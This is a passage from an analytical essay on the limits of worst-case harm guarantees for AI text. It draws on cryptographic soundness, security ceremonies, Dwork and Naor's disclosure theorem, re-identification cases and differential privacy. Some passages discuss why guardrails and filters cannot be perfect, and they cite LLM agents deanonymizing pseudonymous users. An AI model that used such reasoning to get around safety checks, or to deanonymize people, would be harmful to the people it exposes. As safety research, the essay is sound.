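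They replace every part of a symbolic message that the attacker can't decrypt with a blank box. {positive}*k* and {negative}*k* then look the same, since each is a single box. If the clinic sends *k* along with them, the attacker can open both, and they look different. They prove that if two messages look the same in this sense, no efficient attacker can tell the corresponding bit strings apart with more than a negligible advantage. The proof is a reduction that changes one message into the other in small steps, like the one that turned "positive" into "negative" bit by bit.

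The theorem holds only under conditions that the symbolic notation doesn't show. It excludes *key cycles*, such as a key encrypted with itself. The notation treats {*k*}*k* like any other ciphertext, but the usual definitions of secure encryption don't guarantee that it is secure. The cipher must also conceal whether two ciphertexts use the same key, and it must hide message length, which most ciphers don't.

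Abadi and Rogaway's attacker only examines data. An attacker who also interferes is harder to handle, as Lowe's repaired protocol shows. According to *A Computational Analysis of the Needham-Schroeder Protocol*, the repaired version can be attacked if it uses ElGamal, a well-known public-key cipher that is secure against eavesdroppers. An attacker can alter an ElGamal ciphertext, without reading it, so that the message inside changes predictably. None of the five rules permits this. The same paper proves the protocol secure if the encryption meets a stronger standard, which requires it to withstand an attacker who can have other ciphertexts decrypted.

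Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) built an idealised library of cryptographic operations that protocol designers can use much like Dolev–Yao symbols. The library's real implementation is provably secure against active attacks, and they used it to prove the repaired protocol secure. They also showed that soundness results this strong cannot, in general, extend to the usual symbolic treatment of hash functions.

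Cryptographers check the assumption that attackers will keep to the Dolev–Yao rules. For some combinations of protocol and cipher, they can prove that breaking the rules would require solving a hard problem, and for others they know that the proof fails.

### Adding people to the protocol

According to *X Men*, standard tools model every participant except the attacker, whether a computer or a human user, as an honest process that follows the specification. Carl Ellison proposed studying the *security ceremony*, which extends a protocol to include the people who use it as participants in their own right. He expected variants of existing protocol methods to work on ceremonies.

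Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2016), in *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols*, turned this idea into something Tamarin can check. A person in their model can send, receive, join and split messages and has an unlimited memory, but can't encrypt or decrypt without a computer. An error is any departure from the steps that the protocol assigns to the person, whatever the reason for it. They describe four kinds of people:

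- An *infallible* person follows every step.
- A *skilled* person knows the steps but may make certain specified mistakes, such as skipping a check.
- A *rule-based* person doesn't know the protocol and may do anything that a few simple rules don't forbid.
- An *untrained* person has no rules and may blindly follow the attacker's instructions.

Modelling a skilled person who makes mistakes requires a list of possible errors. Basin and colleagues describe that approach but start instead with an untrained person, who can do anything the model permits, and add rules that remove behaviours. They therefore don't have to foresee each mistake, only state what a person will reliably do or avoid. Their method is the closest existing counterpart to narrowing the unrestricted reader into a reader class.

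The model formalises four rules. A person may refuse to tell anyone a certain kind of information, or may tell it only to one trusted recipient over a confidential channel. A person may also refuse to accept some kinds of information from others, such as a link to a software update, or may compare incoming information with what they knew at the start. The model also contains any number of other people, all untrained, whom the attacker can recruit.

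The MP-Auth protocol lets customers log in to a bank through a computer that an attacker may control. The customer types the password only into a trusted phone, which encrypts it for the bank. Tamarin proves that the protocol is secure for an infallible customer. An untrained customer may type the password into the computer, and the attacker can then log in without the customer. One rule, to enter the password only on the phone, is enough to restore security.

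Payments are harder. The customer types a payment into the computer, the phone displays what the bank received, and the customer presses OK. If the attacker has substituted another payment, an untrained customer may press OK without reading the display. No combination of the four rules prevents this, because none of them requires the customer to see the right payment before pressing OK.

Basin and colleagues therefore changed the protocol so that the phone displays a random code beside the payment, and the customer must type the code to proceed. An untrained customer can still copy the code and ignore the payment. But the new version is secure for a customer who follows the comparison rule by checking the displayed payment against a note of the intended one.

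They then compared MP-Auth with five other phone-based protocols, extending them where necessary to carry a message such as a payment order. The table shows whether the bank can be sure the order came from its customer when the attacker controls the customer's computer.

| Protocol | Infallible customer | Untrained customer | Does the comparing rule restore security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoolproof | Secure | Secure | Not needed |
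| Cronto, transaction version | Secure | Attack | Yes |
| Google 2-Step | Secure | Attack | Yes |
| One-time password by text message | Secure | Attack | Yes |
| MP-Auth with a typed code | Secure | Attack | Yes |
| MP-Auth with an OK button | Secure | Attack | No |
| Sound-Proof | Attack | Attack | Not applicable |

Phoolproof does best because the customer enters the order on the phone, which signs it before sending it through the computer. The attacker can't forge the signature or change the order. Experts missed this difference, which appears when the model includes the human, in an earlier comparison that rated Phoolproof and Cronto equal in every security category. Phoolproof does less well at login because an attacker who learned the password during an earlier session can reuse it, so the bank can be sure only that the customer's phone took part.

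Basin and colleagues admit that most people don't fit neatly into one of their classes. A more realistic model of a person would combine some rules with occasional slips, but that greatly increases the number of behaviours to check. *Modelling human threats in security ceremonies* (2022) arranges combinations of human threats into a structure called a lattice and uses Tamarin to check which of them a ceremony can withstand. Other researchers can add new threats to the lattice. *X Men*, however, describes the analysis of ceremonies as a discipline "still in its childhood", without widely recognised methods.

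### Comparing codes and reading prose

The untrained customer resembles the unrestricted reader, and the result for secrecy is just as bad. No protocol can keep secret anything that an untrained person knows, because the attacker can ask for it. Phoolproof still protects the bank from forged orders, because a customer who may do "anything" in the model can only invent, send, receive and store messages, and no sequence of these actions gives the attacker the phone's signing key. People who read a leaflet can do far more than these four things.

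The definition of success is also narrow. Phoolproof has to ensure only that the customer really sent the order. Suppose a fraudster calls, claiming to be from the bank, and persuades the customer to enter a payment to the fraudster's account on the phone. The protocol has still met its definition, because the customer did send the order, even though the money is gone. Google 2-Step has a similar gap at login. Its proof shows only that the customer recently took part, which is true even if the customer read the code aloud to a fraudster. The proofs hold for people who believe everything they hear because being deceived doesn't count as a failure.

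In the model, a message is a symbol with a label such as "password" or "payment". It has no meaning, so it can't give a customer reasons to abandon a rule, though a fraudster's phone call may consist mostly of such reasons. Basin and colleagues assume that a rule-based person never applies a rule incorrectly, and that a customer who checks a payment against a written note won't misinterpret the note. These simplifications are reasonable when someone is comparing two account numbers, but they exclude most of what could go wrong when someone is reading a persuasive argument.

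*Layered Analysis of Security Ceremonies* notes that attackers may tailor their attacks to people's beliefs and cultural values. It describes layers from the computer network up to society, but analyzes only the layer where a person interacts with a computer.

Listing errors also requires a standard of correct behaviour. A protocol supplies one by specifying what the person should do at each step. Someone comparing two codes should continue if they match and stop if they don't, so the number of possible errors is limited. The warning about bleach and ammonia doesn't specify what its readers should do next. One reader throws out the ammonia, another phones a friend, and another does nothing, and all of them may have understood the warning. A list of reading errors would also omit the poisoner, who understands the warning correctly.

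## Why does a harm bound over every possible reader come out empty?

If a reader may respond to any text with any act, every text has some possible reader who responds by doing harm. The worst case over all readers is therefore equally bad for a poem, a poison recipe and a blank page, so it can't help anyone decide which to send.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines this kind of reader formally. A *recipient* is any function, computable or not, that takes a message and returns a sequence of actions. Some actions count as harmful, and a message is harmful for a recipient if the recipient's response includes one of them.

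A single recipient may find plenty of messages harmless. The trouble starts when a guarantee has to cover all recipients at once. Take any message *w*, and consider the recipient who does something harmful on receiving *w* and nothing on receiving anything else. This is a function from messages to actions, so the class includes it. For every *w*, then:

max over all recipients of P(harm | *w*) = 1

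The argument holds for any *w*, even "I can't help with that" or an empty reply. A verifier that requires any harm bound below 1 must therefore reject every reply, including the refusal it would have sent instead.

A relative guarantee does hardly any better. If the baseline is silence, every text *w* other than silence fails, because some possible recipient would do harm after reading *w* but not after reading nothing, which raises the probability of harm from 0 to 1. If the baseline is a leaflet already in circulation, only an exact copy passes, because some possible recipient would react to even one corrected spelling mistake. Limiting recipients' computing power, as cryptographers do with attackers, would not exclude these recipients, because telling two readable texts apart takes hardly any computation.

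The main theorem of Amer and colleagues concerns a different difficulty, involving a single, perfectly obedient recipient who carries out any program exactly and never runs out of time or memory. Suppose the message is "run this program, and if it ever finishes, release the gas". The message is harmless only if the program never finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for all programs. If the AI can produce every possible string, any filter that blocks every harmful message to this recipient must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones. Amer and colleagues add that this "is not a theorem about persuasion", because people don't execute instructions in this way.

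A harm bound over every possible reader is empty because, for any message, some possible reader would respond by doing harm. A rule against all such messages therefore bans every message, and a filter can apply it perfectly by blocking everything. Faster computers or better algorithms would not improve the result.

Blocking everything isn't safe for real people either. Amer and colleagues point out that a filter may withhold a warning or a remedy that somebody needs. A person who asks whether bleach and ammonia are safe to mix, and gets a refusal, may go ahead and mix them.

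### Ordinary readers in unlucky circumstances

A modeller could exclude absurd readers, such as one who would poison a neighbour because of a blank page, without excluding any real person. But this would not be enough to fix the bound, because a text's effect also depends on what its readers already know, believe and own, and ordinary readers differ enormously in these respects.

The philosopher Austin observed in *How To Do Things with Words* (1962) that almost any utterance can have almost any effect on a hearer "in sufficiently special circumstances". In one of his examples, a speaker convinces someone that a woman is an adulteress by asking whether it wasn't her handkerchief in another man's bedroom. The question is only about a handkerchief, but the listener infers the adultery by combining it with other things they know.

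*Safe for Whom?* (2025) takes such circumstances into account by rating, from 1 to 7, how likely a piece of advice is to harm a particular user. Advising someone with no income to take on major debt scores 7, as does telling a victim of domestic violence to confront the abuser alone. Generally sound advice can score 3 if it has gaps that matter for the user. None of these readers is mad or malicious, and a verifier without information about their circumstances has to allow for all of them.

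Readers may also have false beliefs. Suppose someone follows correct advice to dilute ammonia with water, not knowing that a housemate has refilled the water bottle with bleach. The mixture will give off poisonous fumes, even though the advice was good and the reader was sensible.

Such cases show that some good advice harms some people. Proving that the bound is empty requires the stronger claim that every informative text can lead to harm if the reader has the wrong *side information*, meaning whatever the reader already knows or has from other sources. Computer scientists have proved a theorem of this form about databases.

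### The theorem on databases

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database that publishes statistics about people should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they couldn't have learned without it. This is close to semantic security for ciphers, which Goldwasser and Micali defined a few years later. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that useful databases can't meet this standard, although ciphers can. Dwork and Naor set out the full argument in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010).

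In their example, people's exact heights are private, but a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. Somebody knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That reveals little on its own, but combined with the published average it gives her exact height, even if she is not in the database.

The theorem compares two people who hold the same note. One of them can also consult the database, through whatever mechanism its owners use to protect privacy, and the other can't. If certain assumptions hold, there is always a note that almost always lets the first person discover a secret and hardly ever helps the second. In the simpler version of the theorem, where the mechanism publishes its answers exactly, the assumptions are:

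- The published answers are hard to predict. Dwork and Naor measure this by *min-entropy*, which is *k* bits if the best possible guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵏ. To hide a secret of *ℓ* bits, the answers need a min-entropy of 3*ℓ* bits plus a safety margin.
- The database almost always contains a secret of that length. The probability that it doesn't is at most γ.
- The mechanism already protects privacy against people without side information, who can expose a secret with probability at most μ.

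The writer of the note can see the database, and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a secret *y* from the database.
2. Work out the answers *w* that the mechanism will publish.
3. Feed *w* and a random number *s* into a *randomness extractor*, a function that turns unpredictable but uneven data into a shorter string *r* that looks like a series of coin tosses.
4. Use *r* as a one-time pad, flipping each bit of *y* wherever *r* has a 1.

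The note consists of *s* and the scrambled secret, which Dwork and Naor write as (*s*, *y* ⊕ *r*). A person who has read the published answers can calculate *r* from *w* and *s*, and then flip the bits back. To anyone else, the note looks like random digits. If δ measures how far *r* falls short of perfect randomness, the first person's chance of success exceeds the second's by at least:

1 − (γ + μ + δ + 2⁻ˡ), where *l* = *ℓ*

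A 20-bit secret is roughly a six-digit number. If δ is one in a million, the safety margin is about 40 bits, so the answers need 100 bits of min-entropy. A hundred yes-or-no questions would provide that much if each answer were as unpredictable as a coin toss. If γ and μ are each 1 per cent, the gap between the two people is nearly 98 percentage points.

The owners might try to protect the secret by making the answers less precise. Dwork and Naor's second theorem covers this case by replacing the extractor with one that tolerates small errors. If every version the mechanism might publish is close to the truth, any two versions are also close to each other. A note locked using one version can therefore be unlocked using another, as long as the answers are unpredictable enough to leave room for the error correction.

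Limiting the reader's computing power doesn't help either. If the note's writer can find a secret efficiently, writing and opening the note take little more work than running the mechanism and using the database honestly. Dwork and Naor write that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". The attack would fail if the database published nothing, or random noise, but then nobody would learn anything from it.

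*From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) restates the theorem with a simpler kind of side information, knowledge of every record except one. Someone who knows the ages of nine out of ten patients, and learns that the average age of all ten is 50, can subtract the sum of those nine from 500 to get the tenth.

*Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (2018) adapts the theorem, in a restricted form, beyond privacy to show that a system will always violate equal treatment for some subpopulation. The background condition that picks out the subpopulation takes the place of side information. This is a precedent for applying the argument to other harms, but unequal treatment and disclosure are both statistical properties of a system's output, while harm from text also involves what a reader does next.

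### A boiling point as a key

Suppose a laboratory keeps its poisons in a cupboard with a four-digit lock, and the code is 5208. A former technician who knew the code left a note with instructions to take the boiling point of an obscure solvent in tenths of a degree and add 4871 digit by digit, without carrying. Someone who wants to poison a colleague finds the note but doesn't know the boiling point, so they ask an AI system for it.

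The AI correctly says that the solvent boils at 143.7 °C. The reader adds 4, 8, 7 and 1 to the four digits in order, keeps the last digit of each sum, and gets 5208, the code that opens the cupboard. The correct answer is dangerous in this reader's hands. A refusal would have left the cupboard shut, as would a wrong answer such as 143.8, which gives 5209.

A verifier is given only a chemistry question and a correct reply, so it cannot detect the note. If its reader class includes people with any side information, it has to assume that such a note exists. The same goes for a train time, a football score or a definition, since somebody could have used any of them to lock a note. If harm is measured relative to silence, the only texts certain to pass this test are those that tell the reader nothing new. This is slightly better than the result for unrestricted readers, for whom even meaningless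 text might trigger harm, but a system that can't tell readers anything new is no more useful than a silent one.

The size of the secret does depend on how unpredictable the answer is. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, stress that Dwork and Naor's proof needs a secret with less min-entropy than the useful answer. The cupboard example breaks this condition if the finder of the note knows that the solvent boils somewhere between 50.0 and 199.9 °C. That range contains only 1,500 possible answers, so the note alone cuts the possible codes from 10,000 to 1,500. The last three digits of the boiling point would hide a three-digit code much better. Water's boiling point couldn't hide a code at all, because the reader already knows it.

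Longer answers can protect much larger secrets. A few paragraphs on an unfamiliar subject may be unpredictable enough to the reader to produce a 128-bit key. An ordinary cipher can use that key to encrypt a file of any length, including complete instructions for making a poison.

Real people rarely hold locked notes, but some hold information that works in a similar way. A man who knows that his former partner always takes the last bus home may ask an AI when it leaves so that he can be waiting at the stop. The timetable is public, and almost everyone who asks for it just wants to catch a bus.

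### Why no such note defeats encryption

Dwork explains why ciphers can meet a standard that databases can't. The recipient of an encrypted message has a decryption key that the eavesdropper lacks. A database's user corresponds to the recipient and its adversary to the eavesdropper, but Dwork points out that "they are one and the same", so attackers learn whatever the database reveals to honest users.

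The lack of a key also makes the locked note possible. Suppose somebody knows that the clinic's encrypted record contains the word "positive" and wants to write a note that only the eavesdropper can unlock. They would have to use the ciphertext as the note's key. But encryption is randomized each time, so they don't know which of the many possible ciphertexts the eavesdropper will intercept. Someone writing a note about the database can use its output as the key, because anyone with the data can predict what an accurate database will publish. Likewise, the technician could look up the boiling point years in advance and lock a note with it, because a correct AI would give everyone the same figure. An AI could prevent this by giving random boiling points, but its answers would be useless to chemists.

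Cryptographers also have to restrict side information. An eavesdropper with the clinic's decryption key could read the whole record, so security proofs assume that the eavesdropper doesn't have it. But this assumption excludes only knowledge of one secret string, which the clinic generated and can take steps to guard. For readers of AI text, the dangerous side information could be anything, and most of it existed before the AI wrote the text.

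### Does the theorem carry over to harm?

Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived" and warn against giving up on the study of disclosure. They prove only that such an adversary exists. Its note has to come from a source that already has the secret, and a technician who wanted the finder to open the cupboard could have written down the code instead. Almost nobody holds such a note, which matters a great deal to someone estimating how often AI text causes harm. But a worst-case proof has to cover every reader, so a single reader with such a note still refutes it.

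Wang, Wang and colleagues (2012) object in *Inferential or Differential* that the theorem's adversary is a computer program, whereas a human would judge the side information differently. Someone who learns that a person takes HIV tests ten times more often than average has already learned something private, even without knowing the average. They conclude that the theorem's practical meaning is unclear.

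This is a good objection to the examples of Terry Gross's height and the bus, where the man already knew something dangerous before he asked for the timetable. It doesn't affect the general construction, where the note looks like random digits to humans and programs alike. But it does weaken the theorem as evidence about real readers, because the side information people pick up by chance often gives something away by itself, and it usually takes a deliberate writer to produce side information that doesn't.

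Learning something is also different from acting on it. Dwork and Naor's adversary wins by producing a string that counts as a breach, which it can calculate from the note and the answers. The reader with the cupboard code still has to go to the cupboard, take the poison and use it. Austin says that words affect other people in "a fundamentally different sense of cause" from physical pressure, because they work through the conventions of language.

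The argument about harm therefore also has to assume that some reader with the right side information would act on it. This is a modest assumption, since some people do poison others, and a reader may come to harm just by following the advice, as with the bottle of bleach. But it doesn't guarantee that the probability of harm is 1, because a would-be poisoner may lose their nerve or a colleague may catch them at the cupboard. With realistic readers, the worst-case probability is high, though nobody knows it exactly. That still rules out a guarantee of one in a million, but the bound is no longer empty in the strict sense.

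Database owners always have a safe option, because a database that publishes nothing is perfectly private. An AI has no such option, since withholding information can also cause harm. If it doesn't warn a reader against mixing bleach and ammonia, for example, the reader may mix them and inhale toxic gas.

Saeidian and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the theorem. They would let a database reveal facts about a population, such as average heights, that an analyst who knew the population well could have predicted, and would protect the details that even this analyst couldn't have guessed. They prove that a suitable mechanism can prevent any adversary, whatever their prior beliefs, from becoming certain of any detail above a chosen level of min-entropy. In their view, publishing an accurate average does not violate Gross's privacy, because someone who already knew how women's heights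 are distributed could have made the same inference from the note.

A similar rule for AI text would release facts that experts could predict, such as the boiling point, and withhold surprising ones. That seems right for the boiling point, but how dangerous a fact is has little to do with how surprising it is. If one of two unlabelled bottles contains poison, one bit is enough to identify it, and a person who gets that bit wrong may die. The rule suits privacy better because much of what people want to keep private, such as a full medical history, is detailed and hard to guess.

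### Leaving the reader out of the game

A formal definition can avoid these difficulties by not mentioning the reader. Villa and colleagues do this in their security games for AI. They assume a yes-or-no test for helpfulness and harmlessness that has three inputs: the user's prompt, the context (such as the developer's instructions or retrieved documents) and the answer.

The test does not account for what the reader already knows, as one of their own examples shows. They say that the answer 13 + 27 = 3.14 would harm a student who believed it. It would not harm a student who knew better, but if both typed the same question in the same context, the test would have to give the same verdict for both.

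This omission is reasonable because they are studying how the parts of a system fit together. They prove, for instance, that combining a component that proposes answers with one that filters them is secure if each is secure for its own share of the test. Such a proof doesn't require a definition of what counts as harmless.

The trouble comes when somebody tries to fill in the test. Suppose an answer passes only if no possible reader would do harm after reading it. Every answer then fails, so no system can meet the requirement that its answers usually pass when nobody is attacking. The security requirement, oddly, becomes trivial. Villa and colleagues measure an attacker's advantage by how much more often the system fails under attack than it does without one:

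Advantage = P(failure under attack) − P(failure without attack)

Both probabilities are now 1, so the advantage is zero for every attacker, and an AI that gave out poison recipes on request would be perfectly secure by this measure.

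## How did data privacy get round the same obstacle?

Researchers in data privacy have dealt with side information in two ways. Some assumed a limit on what recipients know and promised that those recipients would learn nothing about any individual. Outside data repeatedly proved those assumptions wrong. Others assumed no limit and promised only that one person's data would make little difference to what anybody learns or does. This weaker promise has held up better, but it needs a baseline for comparison, and a good one is hard to find for AI text.

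### Assuming what outsiders know

In the 1990s, the Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees gave researchers medical data on roughly 135,000 employees and their families, and sold a copy to industry. It believed the data were anonymous. In *k-anonymity* (2002), Sweeney explains how she found the record of William Weld, then the state's governor. She bought the voter list for Cambridge, where he lived, for twenty dollars. Like the medical data, the list gave each person's birth date, sex and ZIP code, but it also gave their name. Six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and of those only Weld lived in his ZIP code.

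*The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) questions this story because a voter list leaves out everyone who hasn't registered, so a single match could be the wrong person. But Sweeney had also estimated from census data that ZIP code, sex and birth date were probably enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans.

Her remedy was *k-anonymity*. The data holder decides which details outsiders could look up elsewhere, and blurs them until every combination in the table belongs to at least *k* people. Here are six rows from her example, in which *k* is 2, without the column for race:

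| Birth year | Sex | ZIP code | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | m | 0214* | short breath |
| 1965 | m | 0214* | chest pain |
| 1965 | f | 0213* | hypertension |
| 1965 | f | 0213* | hypertension |
| 1967 | m | 0213* | chest pain |
| 1967 | m | 0213* | chest pain |

Somebody looking for a man born in 1965 can't tell which of the first two rows is his. But both women have hypertension, so anyone who knows a neighbour is one of them learns her diagnosis without knowing which row is hers.

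A data holder could fix that by making sure each group contains several diagnoses. Sweeney also explicitly assumes that the data holder can identify every detail that appears in outside sources, and this is harder to fix. She concedes that nobody can always know what each recipient knows, and suggests policies and contracts to deal with the remaining risk.

For some data, the assumption hardly makes sense. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, and offered a million dollars for a better way to predict ratings. Its website said that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't identify them reliably in the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, found that eight of a subscriber's ratings, with their dates, were enough to single out 99 per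 cent of the records, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were up to two weeks out. For 68 per cent, two ratings were enough if the dates were right to within three days. They then identified some subscribers by matching the Netflix data to ratings posted under real names on the Internet Movie Database, and uncovered their apparent political preferences.

A few ratings are enough to identify a subscriber because each one rules out most of the others. If each dated rating eliminated nine in ten of the remaining candidates, six ratings would reduce 480,000 people to fewer than one. Netflix couldn't have obscured only the identifying details, because any film might be one that a subscriber had mentioned to a colleague or wanted to keep private.

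An assumption about outsiders can also be true when someone makes it and false later. Narayanan and Shmatikov needed a neat table of ratings to identify people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI agents can now identify people behind pseudonyms from their ordinary posts and conversations, which would take a human investigator hours. People who posted under a pseudonym ten years ago, assuming nobody would have time to trace them, can't take their posts back from everyone who has copied them.

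### Writing the assumption into the definition

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved in 2011 that no mechanism can guarantee both privacy and usefulness without assumptions about the data. Their "no free lunch" theorem applies to any mechanism accurate enough to distinguish databases that give different answers to a sensitive question. For some pattern of data, an attacker who could only guess the answer beforehand will almost certainly know it after seeing the output.

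Suppose everybody knows that a disease infected either all 500 people in a village or none of them. A clinic counts the cases, changes the total by a small random amount, and publishes 497. Everybody now knows that Alice, who lives there, had the disease. Leaving out her record wouldn't have helped, because the clinic would still have published a number close to 500. To promise that outsiders learn nothing about Alice, the clinic would have to assume that her neighbours' data reveal little about hers.

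*On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives a more ordinary example. An insurer reads a study that links smoking to lung disease and raises its premiums for smokers. If Alice smokes, she pays more, whether or not she took part in the study.

Bassily, Groce and colleagues, in *Coupled-Worlds Privacy*, don't count this as a violation of her privacy, since most studies aim to learn such general facts. They compare the real world, where the recipient sees results computed from all the data, with one where a program has to imitate those results using a scrubbed version of the data, such as one without Alice's record. The results are private if recipients can hardly tell them from the imitation. The village count passes this test because a count without Alice reveals just as much.

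Their definition also makes the assumptions about recipients explicit, because whoever uses it must specify a class of probability distributions describing what the data might be and what the recipient might already know. Facebook could publish its users' exact average income if it assumed, reasonably, that no recipient knows nearly all its users' incomes. The recipient's uncertainty about millions of other incomes would hide each person's.

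The guarantee depends on at least one distribution in the class describing reality well. It can also fail when someone combines two releases that are each private on their own. Suppose a small website publishes its members' exact total income on Monday, Alice joins on Tuesday, and the website publishes the new total on Wednesday. If nobody else has joined or left, anyone can subtract one total from the other to get Alice's income. Bassily and colleagues need an extra condition to prove that repeated releases are safe. This matters for chatbots too, because users can choose their next question after seeing the last answer.

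If the class contains every possible distribution, the definition becomes equivalent to differential privacy, which makes no assumptions about what recipients know.

### A weaker promise about every recipient

Dwork presented *differential privacy* as a response to the impossibility theorem on databases. It requires every output to be almost as likely with any one person's record as without it. Formally, a randomised mechanism *K* is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in at most one record, and any set *S* of outputs:

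P(*K*(*D*₁) is in *S*) ≤ exp(ε) × P(*K*(*D*₂) is in *S*)

Here exp(ε) is the constant 2.718… raised to the power ε, which is only slightly more than 1 when ε is small.

Suppose Alice is considering joining a medical study but worries that an insurer will read the results and refuse to cover her. If she stays out, the probability that it refuses is 1 per cent. If ε is 0.1, exp(ε) is about 1.105, so taking part can raise the probability to at most 1.105 per cent. This limit holds however the insurer reasons and whatever else it knows about her. The study's findings may still hurt her. If she smokes and the study leads insurers to turn down half of all smokers, her risk may rise from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. The guarantee is only that it would have risen almost as much if she had stayed out.

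The mechanism adds a random error to each published count, such as the number of smokers in the study. Each increase of one in the size of the error makes it less likely by a factor of exp(ε), so when ε is 0.1, an error of 11 is about 10 per cent less likely than an error of 10. Removing Alice changes the true count by at most one, so the probability of each published number changes by a factor of at most exp(0.1), as the definition requires. The typical error is about ten people, which hardly matters in a study of 100,000 but would make the count useless in a study of 30.

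The promise gets weaker for groups, because the factor for *c* people together is exp(ε*c*). If Alice has nine relatives in the study and all ten withdraw or take part together, a 1 per cent risk can rise to 2.7 per cent. For 50 people the factor is about 148, so the bound on a 1 per cent risk is above 100 per cent and no longer limits it. Dwork expects this, because a statistical database is supposed to reveal facts about large groups.

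### Why the bound holds for any reader

Alice's insurer may be irrational or malicious, but her record can affect its decision only through the published results. If those results are almost equally likely with and without her record, so is every decision the insurer might make. Likewise, a reader's responses to two sources of text can't differ more than the sources do, however strange the reader is.

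*Total variation distance* measures how much two sources differ. It is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of texts. Suppose somebody asks two versions of a household assistant how to remove a stain:

| Reply | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Use soap | 60% | 55% |
| Use vinegar | 38% | 40% |
| Use bleach | 2% | 5% |

The distance is 5 per cent, because the new version recommends vinegar or bleach 45 per cent of the time and the old one 40 per cent. A reader who has an accident only when bleach is recommended is 3 percentage points more likely to have one with the new version. A reader who does harm after either recommendation is 5 points more likely to do so, which is the largest increase possible for any reader.

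To prove this for any number of replies, let *h*(*y*) be the probability that a given reader does harm after reading the text *y*. Then:

P(harm | new) − P(harm | old) = sum over all *y* of *h*(*y*) × [P(*y* | new) − P(*y* | old)]

Since *h*(*y*) is between 0 and 1, the sum is largest for a reader who always does harm after texts that are more likely under the new version, and never after the others. For that reader, the sum equals the total variation distance.

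An attacker's advantage in the encryption game is a difference of the same kind. With unlimited computing power, the best possible advantage equals the total variation distance between the two ciphertexts. But two fixed, different texts are always at distance 1, the maximum, so even correcting a spelling mistake can defeat a relative guarantee. The bound is useful only if the two sources often produce exactly the same text, or if readers can't tell their texts apart.

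Some *watermarks* have this second property. A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets someone with a key recognise a model's output. *SoK* (2024), a survey of the field, calls a watermark undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish watermarked text from the model's normal output. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) requires this even when the adversary chooses each prompt after seeing earlier replies. As with the blackmailer and the encrypted record, if watermarked text led to noticeably more harm than normal output, the difference would reveal the watermark, provided an efficient algorithm could imitate the reader. So a relative guarantee about readable AI text can cover almost every reader. It shows only that the watermark adds no harm, since the original model may already give out poison recipes.

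Serious harm is also possible when the total variation distance is small. Kasiviswanathan and Smith describe a mechanism that picks one of *n* people at random and publishes that person's entire record. With a million people, changing Alice's record shifts the output probabilities by only one part in a million, yet the mechanism always exposes somebody. Differential privacy rules this out because it limits the ratio of the probabilities instead of the gap between them. If an output is impossible without Alice's real record, it must also be impossible with it. For a chatbot, an allowed gap of one in a thousand would permit a thousand extra harmful replies in every million. Limiting the ratio would keep rare harms rare, but the chatbot could then give only replies that the baseline might also give.

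### What would the baseline be for AI text?

The simplest baseline, silence, is useless here. An AI's distance from silence is the probability that it replies, so an AI within 1 per cent of silence would have to ignore at least 99 per cent of questions.

A search engine seems a fairer comparison, because a poisoner could have used one anyway, and studies of the capability that AI adds often use it. But total variation distance counts every difference in wording. A chatbot's paragraph almost never matches a page of search results character for character, so the distance is close to 1 even if both contain the same facts. Comparing only the facts would require assuming that readers respond to nothing else, which excludes people who trust a fluent paragraph more than a list of links. That assumption defines a reader class, and somebody would have to show that real readers belong to it.

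The baseline could also be a human expert, such as a pharmacist. If pharmacists give dangerous advice once in a thousand conversations, the AI would be allowed to do so as often. Many people would accept that standard. But customers know whether they are talking to a pharmacist or a machine, so they may react differently to the same words. The comparison also assumes that everyone who asks the AI would otherwise have asked a pharmacist. Someone planning a poisoning might not dare to, and so might have received no advice at all.

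Comparing an AI with its previous version is easier, because the two may often give the same reply to a short question. If they differ by 1 per cent, the update adds at most 1 percentage point of harm. But a hundred such updates could add 100 points, so developers would have to keep comparing new versions with one they had some other reason to trust.

### The cost of staying close to the baseline

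The argument about total variation also applies to benefits. If *h*(*y*) is the probability that a reader recovers from an illness after reading *y*, an AI within 1 per cent of the baseline can cure at most 1 percentage point more of its readers than the baseline does. Limiting the ratio restricts benefits too. If the baseline is a pharmacist whose advice cures 40 per cent of customers with a certain complaint, an AI limited to 1.105 times that baseline can cure at most about 44 per cent. A bound that covers all readers limits help as well as harm because it applies equally to readers who benefit and readers who are harmed.

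Restricting the class of readers doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proves that limiting what a class of ill-intentioned users can learn also limits what similar benign users can learn.

Protecting privacy makes a database only slightly less useful because the baseline for comparison, the same database without one person's record, is already useful. A database of 100,000 patients is almost as good for research without Alice's record as with it. An AI developer would similarly need a baseline that is useful but lacks one dangerous component.

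*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) constructs such a baseline for copyright. For each protected work, the baseline is a model trained without access to that work. The real model may produce any given kind of output at most 2ᵏ times as often as the baseline, where *k* is chosen in advance. One way to achieve this is to split the training data in two, so that each work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. A third model then gives each text the lower of the two models' probabilities, scaled up so that they add to 1. If the two models agree except that each outputs a different memorised poem 1 per cent of the time, the third model outputs neither poem and differs from each of the others by only 1 per cent.

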